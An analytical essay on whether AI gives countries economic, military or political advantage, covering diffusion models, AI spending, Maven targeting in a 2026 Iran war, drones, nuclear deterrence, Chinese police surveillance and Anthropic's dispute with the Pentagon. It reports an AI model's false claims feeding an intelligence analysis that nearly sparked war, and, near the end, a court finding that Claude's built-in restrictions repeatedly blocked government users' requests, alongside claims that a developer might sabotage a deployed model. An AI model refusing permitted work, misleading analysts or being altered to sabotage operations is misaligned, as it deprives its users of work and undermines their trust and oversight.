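Trade and diffusion, the spread of technology to other users and countries, are the two main obstacles to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest despite this trade. The United States and its allies have that much together, but no country has it alone. Forethought illustrates diffusion with American AI instructing German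 workers in German factories to build better robots. The robots and some of the knowledge would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales, as it already does with some chips. The essay tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion, and leaves open whether any country would make one.

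Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, models the contest between diffusion and feedback. In the simplest case, the leader's advantage in technology fades at a rate *a* as the follower copies it, and its advantage in using AI across the economy fades at a rate *b*. But wider use generates experience that improves the technology, with strength *β*, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength *ρ*. The lead grows if

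*βρ* > *ab*.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both rates of fading are 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9. The product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is far more than the product of the rates of fading, 0.04, so the lead grows even though the AI does not improve itself. In another, the rates of fading are 0.25 and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1, and the lead disappears. Hardware shortages complicate the condition because a country needs chips to use AI more widely, but the leader can also use its higher income to buy more chips than the follower.

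Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The lead faded in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of those cases.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. Its results on timing are more informative. A follower that forcefully restricted the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer avoided the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it.

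### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy more widely than other countries do, whoever invented it. He thinks the usual account, leading-sector theory, puts too much weight on invention. That theory holds that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting near-monopoly profits.

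Most of the gain from a new technology comes from reorganising work around it. Ding explains in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that when factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the central steam engine with one electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory layout. Such changes require many competent engineers, so Ding focuses mainly on how countries train them.

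Three historical cases support the theory:

- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** France produced many of the major breakthroughs too. Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics, some of whom learned it at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.
- **The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1913.** Germany led in chemistry, and America sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. But the United States trained a wider base of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its industries, and became the leading economy.
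- **Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. American businesses adopted computers more widely, especially in services, and the United States stayed ahead.

Japan is the most useful test, because leading-sector theory predicts that it should have overtaken the United States. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews of Ding's book, David Kang offers a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people, so it was never likely to have the larger economy. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the US economy. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, with 85% of American GDP per person at its peak and 71% of total GDP, and that power depends on efficiency as well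 as size. Kang is probably right about total size, since Japan had about half the American population and would have needed twice the output per person. But population doesn't explain why Japan's output per person stopped catching up, which is what Ding's theory addresses.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding has some evidence that AI will be, since patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. Drezner also objects that gains which take decades to arrive are of little use to politicians.

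A more serious doubt is whether AI resembles steam and electricity at all. AI may be able to do much of the engineering needed to put it to use, whereas electric motors needed trained engineers to install them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and its own replication drives its spread. Ding said in the EIG interview that self-improving AI might speed up work inside the laboratories, but that companies would still need people to monitor and deploy it and would have to reorganise, which would probably take decades. The interview was in December 2024, when AI agents could do far less without help than they can now.

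*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives Ding some support. It argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's limited capacity to check it becomes the main constraint on growth. Businesses first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. A long engineering project takes much longer to check, and a mistake in it costs more.

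AI systems that could do engineers' work would weaken the part of Ding's theory that depends on a shortage of human engineers. They would also help countries behind the leader, since those with few engineers could rent such systems from abroad. Power plants and factories would still take time to build. So automated research would break the historical pattern only if the leader's technology improved faster than other countries could buy or copy it.

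### Spending and returns in late 2026

Companies are spending as though the gains will be very large. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Fortune, October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though some of it is unrelated to AI. The building boom has left Alphabet and Meta with negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, The Next Web, October 2026).

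Adoption is rising more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The White House gives about 10% for September 2025, but that figure counts only firms that used AI to produce goods and services, so the real increase may be smaller than the difference between the two figures. Much of the use is light. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% every day. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% reported significant use.

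AI's effect on profits is harder to find. In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Companies that sell AI are losing money. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026).

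The clearest effect on national output so far comes from the construction itself. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that American productivity had been growing faster for several years, but that "we haven't really started to see the effects" of generative AI.

Spending therefore far exceeds measured returns. Ding would expect this gap at this stage, and the same thing happened with computers, where many of the gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. But a bubble would look the same. A rise in the share of companies whose profits AI affects would be a better sign than total spending, because it would suggest that companies were reorganising their work and not just buying subscriptions.

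### Whether growth requires a lead

A country can become richer through AI without being ahead of any other country. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer doubts that anybody won the electricity race. The United States gained more from electricity than Britain did, if Ding is right, but Britain still became far richer than it had been with steam.

The countries that use AI most are not those that build the best models. Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. Wide use does not necessarily make a country more productive, but the ranking shows that a country can get access to AI without leading its development. Countries that fall behind can also get AI at low prices as long as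 American and Chinese companies compete for customers. Many Chinese models are free to download and run locally.

When one company controls a market, less of it is left for others, and a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if nobody else has a way around it. To gain either market control or leverage, though, a country needs to lead in only one essential product. The Netherlands has considerable leverage through ASML, even though it is not near the front in AI models. A country that only wants to avoid coercion needs even less, such as a second supplier or a domestic model good enough to fall back on. France announced in early 2026 that government bodies would replace some Microsoft products and other American platforms with domestic ones.

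A government has a stronger economic reason to keep up if it expects growth to accelerate. A two-year delay in adopting AI costs little at today's growth rates, but if growth reached 30% a year, the same delay would leave the country far poorer than its neighbours, which could then outbid it for chips.

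## How AI promises military advantage

Military strength is relative to an opponent's, whereas economic growth can make every country richer at once. Armed forces use AI to find targets, guide weapons, attack and defend computer networks, plan operations and develop new weapons. They have already used it in several of these ways in war, but the use that worries strategists most, disarming a nuclear power, is still theoretical.

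### Maven in the Iran war

Before an air force can strike, someone has to detect a target, identify it, decide to attack it and choose a weapon. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and much of it is desk work with satellite images, intercepted signals and old reports. AI speeds up this work by searching all these sources together and proposing targets.

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. After air strikes in Iraq, a US Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes.

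Maven's biggest use was in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though planners had presumably prepared many of the strikes beforehand. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said Maven picked out the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's model Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning inside the system.

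Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan collects the military's claims about how much AI sped up its work in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said warnings of Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both men were praising their own campaign, but the number of strikes makes a large gain in speed easy to believe.

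*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions are probably better, but a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting still catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

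Faster targeting also produces more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. A team that approves ten targets a day and gets one in a hundred wrong makes a mistake every ten days on average. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day, and the same error rate at that pace would produce more than three mistakes a day. AI reduces the total number of mistakes only if it lowers the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the number of strikes.

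### The Minab school and the course of the war

On the first day of the war, an air strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. American officials have told reporters that US forces were responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

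The extent of AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the whole area was a military site unless they compared new images with old ones. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note that identified the building as a school. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years.

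Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. It found that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's work, says the Pentagon's investigators concluded that excessive use of Maven, faulty intelligence and old images had all contributed.

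These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. An outdated record could have led Maven to recommend the school, and a person could then have approved the strike without checking. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but that would have been a weak check if the human had only Maven's recommendation and a few moments to consider it. Only the inquiry can establish how long the reviewers had and what they saw. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

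Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing military work can speed up such errors. AI could also help catch them. An automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged the school for human review. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence.

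The speed of the strikes did not bring victory either. Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in June *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) argued that none of President Trump's stated goals had been met. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. In November Iran was still striking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

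Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI's help. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The United States had far better targeting AI than Iran, which allowed it to carry out more strikes, and it could destroy almost anything it could find. But the strikes did not make Iran give in. Its government survived the death of its supreme leader on the first day and went on fighting.

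### Drones in Ukraine

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further orders. Most weapons in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet, a drone that explodes on impact, carries a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets during the final approach. Such software is useful because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. According to the paper, neither side has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm.

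Drones have so far mostly helped the defender in Ukraine's ground war. Cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured assaults ruinous for the attacker. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, so they suffer more when both armies get better at finding and hitting targets.

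Drones also helped Azerbaijan, the attacker, take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. The difference from Ukraine may be that Azerbaijan adopted drones early, against an enemy without good defenses against them, whereas both sides in Ukraine have many. The defender's advantage also seems to apply more to holding land than to protecting things. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there without taking any ground.

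A lead in drones is hard to keep. The war has shortened development from years to months, and Kempkey and colleagues describe how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. As such weapons get cheaper and more capable, quantity may matter more, which would favour countries with large factories over those with the best AI models. A RAND assessment cited by Kempkey and colleagues makes this point, but predicts that sophisticated weapons will still have a role.

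### Cyber operations, planning and weapons research

AI helps attackers find weaknesses in military networks and helps defenders find and repair them. Fearon thinks this could slightly favor peace if two rivals are about equally good at it, because a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated the army's communications has less confidence in any complicated operation, and so less reason to start one. If only one side had the capability, it could protect its own networks while shutting down its rival's, which would make its conventional forces far more effective for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. The effects of a cyberattack are also usually temporary, so the attacker would have to act before they ended.

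In planning, AI can compare more options than a staff could and match weapons to targets. It is much less able to foresee what an enemy will do. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no computer, however intelligent, can predict the choice before the order goes out. Wars also involve too many interacting events to forecast precisely, and there is little real data for testing forecasts.

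Planners can also believe AI when it is wrong. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that the United States and China came close to war over an intelligence analysis that a person had produced but that relied on false claims from an AI model. In a crisis, officials may not have time to check such claims, and an adversary might try to feed their systems misleading information.

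Weapons research could eventually matter most, because it affects all the other uses. AI already does well at narrow, well-defined problems such as predicting protein structures. But a new weapon takes longer to have an effect than a new prediction, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, training and, as Fearon puts it, thousands of small decisions that people in different organisations disagree about. He thinks the biggest military gains may therefore go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. That would slowly turn the economic power described in the last section into military power.

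### The threat to nuclear deterrence

Those who argue that superintelligence could give a decisive strategic advantage assume that these delays would shrink enough for the leader to build new weapons and disarm its rivals before they caught up. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists four powers that proponents expect superintelligence to bring: irresistible military and cyber attack, near-perfect defence, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics.

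Any plan to gain military advantage through AI has to deal with nuclear weapons. A country has a secure second strike if it could still retaliate after the worst attack its enemy could make. Such a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, which is why North Korea, with 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

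AI might remove this protection in two main ways. It could combine data from many sensors to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive today because they are hard to find. An attacker could then destroy them all at once. Or AI could improve missile defence enough to stop the few missiles that survived an attack. Some writers add that AI might disable the networks that carry launch orders.

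The difficulty is that an attacker has to succeed almost completely. Suppose that a country has 100 submarines and mobile launchers and that its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives to fire back. A shield that stopped 99% of 200 warheads would let through two on average. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, since one decoy that the sensors couldn't recognise might save dozens of launchers. That makes the odds even harder to estimate, and nobody can rehearse the attack to measure them.

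Fearon argues that a threatened country would also have many cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or put submarines in large inland lakes where enemy navies can't follow. It could isolate its launch systems more strictly from outside networks. To get past better missile defence, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver warheads without missiles. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give any country high confidence that a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces would succeed.

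Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because superintelligence is by definition hard to imagine. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them, and reply to Fearon that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. This is a fair warning against certainty, but they don't identify a way around the countermeasures, and some limits apply to any intelligence. Besides ideas, the attacker would need sensors and missiles, and would have to build them while its rival was moving its submarines.

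Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. His countermeasures work only if a country sees the danger and has time to respond, and he accepts that the delay between a new threat and the response could matter. A country could, for example, discover that its enemy can track its submarines only when it is too late to build countermeasures. A disarming strike would therefore depend on a very fast, well-hidden breakthrough that the attacker could also quickly turn into hardware. That combination seems unlikely, though a cyberattack would need less hardware than other methods.

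Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. A country that believes its deterrent is about to become useless has a reason to use it, or threaten to, while it still works. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection of an "imperative to strike first". Less drastically, a worried government might prepare to launch at the first warning or hand part of the launch decision to a machine, and either step would make a false alarm more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the dead hand, to ensure retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal again to weaker states that are losing ground.

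### Uncertain strength, preventive war and Taiwan

Governments find it hard to compare their own strength in AI with a rival's because AI can't be counted the way missiles can. A government can estimate how many chips a rival has, but it can't easily see how good the rival's unreleased models are or how well its army uses them. Even developers often misjudge what a model can do. The choice of measure also matters a lot, as Maven shows. It was worse than a human analyst on the old accuracy tests but extraordinary when judged by the number of strikes.

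Such uncertainty can lead to war when both sides think they would win. One side may overrate its own systems, or may have already lost some of them to a cyberattack it hasn't detected. Sarah Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so reaching AGI sooner might make the world safer. Brundage, in the same collection, draws the opposite lesson, because haste encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument holds only if AGI makes strength easier to judge, which is doubtful if models keep improving afterwards.

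Governments also worry about where a rival will be in a few years. States that expected a rival to overtake them have sometimes started a preventive war, meaning a war to stop the rival while they still could. A simple calculation shows when this might tempt a government over AI. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the probability that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile if

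*sqL* > *C*.

For now the left side is probably small. Many leaders treat superintelligence as science fiction, which puts *q* near zero, and bombing data centres might only delay a rival that could rebuild them. Against a nuclear power, *C* could be the destruction of the attacker's own cities. China might also expect to copy American advances and use them better, in which case losing the race to AGI would do it little harm. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could even control an AGI that a private company had built.

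This could change quickly if one side saw clear signs that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Cyberattacks and sabotage are more likely than bombing, because they cost less and the attacker may be able to deny them. Some strategists hope to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

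Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a crisis, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own. American AI companies depend on those factories, while export controls already limit what China can buy from them. If Beijing believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, it could blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Washington would have more reason to fight for the island. Capturing the factories would be less useful to China than cutting them off, because they need machines and materials from abroad.

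Fearon suggests that better targeting with AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific in the first days of an attack on Taiwan, although mobile launchers and submarines would be harder to hit. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI boom, and none of these studies has shown that chips would decide whether it attacks. An AI race would more plausibly make a crisis that began for other reasons harder to end.

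### Where a lead matters

A country's position relative to its rivals matters more for military uses of AI than for domestic control or economic growth. Cooper praised AI for letting American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", an advantage that would disappear if the enemy became equally fast. Submarine hunters compete with submarines, missile shields with missiles, and network intruders with network defenders. A country that falls behind in one of these contests can lose protection it once had, even if its own equipment has not gotten worse.

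The country with the best AI in general may not win every contest. The outcome depends on whether soldiers have enough AI to use against a particular enemy. A country can also benefit from another country's AI. US Central Command reportedly used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, and it has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

Some military uses of AI do not require better models than the enemy's. A faster warning to a pilot saves lives however capable the enemy's models are, and so does a check that detects a school on a target list. An army defending its own territory can do a great deal with cheap drones, as Ukraine has. Network defense is a partial exception, because defenders have to keep up with the best attackers.

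The most important exception is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can be safe from conquest with worse AI than its rival's, as long as that AI, together with decoys, submarines and secure communications, leaves the rival unsure that it could destroy the whole nuclear arsenal. A government that wants to coerce or disarm such a power would need a very large lead in AI, and might still fail.

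## How the three motives strengthen and obstruct one another

Governments rarely get AI that serves only one purpose. A company that sells facial recognition to the police can sell nearly the same software to shops, and one language model can draft advertisements, sort intercepted messages or search records about citizens. Government spending on control can therefore make the country's companies richer, and their products can strengthen its army. But police, businesses and armies want different things from the companies that supply them, and sometimes one can get what it wants only if another loses out.

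### Protests, police contracts and new software

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repression and innovation reinforce each other in China. It examined whether police bought more facial recognition after unrest, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the contracts made the suppliers more innovative.

The economists took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. From nearly three million government contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition firms. Chinese firms have to register new software with the industry ministry, so they could also count the software each of 7,837 firms produced.

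When a prefecture (roughly a city and the area around it) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. By the paper's averages, about 18 extra incidents were followed by 0.7 more contracts than the normal 1.7.

A booming city might have both more protests and more police spending, without one causing the other. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious connection with police software budgets. They started with 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38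 standard deviations. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. The effect looks real, but 0.24 is probably the safer estimate.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most AI had bought it in response to unrest. The economists therefore compared how similar weather that favors protest affected unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did little. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from the police systems rather than from better local government in general. Two of the four versions of the main estimate are statistically significant only at the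 loosest of the usual thresholds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The contracts also led suppliers to develop more software. Beraja and colleagues followed firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. Firms whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a prefecture with similar unrest gained between four and ten fewer products, depending on the method, although one of the lower estimates could be due to chance.

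Police contractors also became about three times as likely to begin exporting. This is the weakest of the findings, because only about 1% of them, probably about a dozen firms, had exported anything.

A typical firm might go through the loop like this. It has 22 registered products, the average before a first contract, when protests break out in a city where it has never worked. The next quarter, the city's police hire it to build a facial recognition system. Police in Heilongjiang province signed a real contract of this kind in August 2018, for a system covering at least 30 million people. The firm can now improve its software with a collection of face images that retailers could not supply. Two years later it has 32 products, plus any it would have added without the contract, and some of the new ones help retailers recognise customers. The police have better equipment when the weather next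 favours protests, and they have hired fewer recruits, more of them for desk jobs. The firm can offer its improved software to the next city that has a protest.

The study measured the parts of this loop separately and did not test whether the software that firms developed after a contract was better at preventing unrest than what the police already had. Beraja and colleagues note that they inferred the political motive for a contract from its timing, since no contract states one. They also note that most of the new products were small improvements, and that a study of facial-recognition firms can't show whether other kinds of AI lost money or talent to them. Finally, they say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

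The loop probably does not carry over in full to today's language models. Facial-recognition firms badly needed the millions of labelled faces that police held. Developers of language models mostly need computing power, capital and a great deal of text, and police files supply little of these. When a police bureau installs a free model such as DeepSeek's on its own machines, the developer may get neither money nor data.

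Advances in facial recognition also carry over to commercial products more readily than advances in chatbot censorship. Picking a protester out of a crowd is technically much like picking out a regular customer, so improving one improves the other. Making a chatbot better at withholding what its users want to know does not make it more useful to a business. The loop seems more likely to continue in video surveillance, where police still control the most valuable footage.

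### Who buys surveillance systems abroad

Demand from its own police may also have given China an export industry. The 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. China did not have the same advantage in the other advanced products the economists examined, such as robots and genomic equipment.

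The buyers differed too. The average number of deals that each kind of country signed was:

| | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese sellers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American sellers | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The study shows that less democratic governments buy more surveillance AI than would be expected from their purchases of other advanced technology, and that they tend to buy it from China. Strong democracies still bought more of it overall, so the study does not show that dictators are the main market.

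They are also especially likely to buy Chinese systems in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases did not rise before the unrest began, and they did not buy more robots or other advanced products from China in those years. Strong democracies showed no such pattern. This is reasonable evidence that unrest leads some governments to buy surveillance systems, as it led Chinese police to do.

The effects of the purchases are less clear. Elections and other institutions tended to get worse around the same time, but the cameras may not have caused this, since a ruler who has decided to stay in power might both weaken the courts and buy cameras. The study counts deals regardless of size, so a system for one building counts as much as one for a capital city. It includes sales to private companies, some of which pass the products on to governments. American firms may also be less willing to announce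 sales to unpopular regimes, although excluding the United States from the comparison hardly changed the results.

China gets revenue from this trade, and perhaps influence if customers depend on Chinese firms for repairs and updates.

### Companies, armies and foreign threats

Armies once paid for much of the research that businesses later used. The internet, for example, grew out of a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Frontier AI has mostly spread in the opposite direction, with private companies building models for ordinary customers and armies adapting them.

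Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because its dispute with the Pentagon led to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the military started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and that July the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that military records, which The Intercept obtained by going to court, also show close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

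An agreement of this size does little to pay for frontier models, since it comes to at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue. It also gives the developer little data. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, so it cannot learn from those questions as a Chinese firm can learn from police footage. The Pentagon has more influence over AI companies through its contractors, which include many of the largest firms in the country. An AI company that loses the Pentagon's approval may lose business with all of them.

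Foreign threats can also give a government more power at home. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, in the name of finding foreign terrorists, until Congress ended the programme in 2015. China's government has described its surveillance of Uyghurs as counter-terrorism. A government competing over AI could similarly say that it needs its citizens' data to keep up with a rival or to catch that rival's spies.

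Officials can also use laws aimed at foreign enemies against domestic companies. In 2010 Congress let the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage their products. The Pentagon's instructions for the law mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. In 2026 the Pentagon used the law against Anthropic, a San Francisco company.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

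In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic had already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to give up most of its remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

A single contract term thus covered both domestic control and military force, because both would use the same model. How much the term allowed depended on what the law forbade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Anthropic had no technical means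 of enforcing its limits, which existed only in the contract.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

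Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The order gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude running inside the Maven targeting system.

Anthropic sued in California and won most of its case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had done so without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law. An under secretary, Emil Michael, had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might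 sabotage a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI from another company.

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

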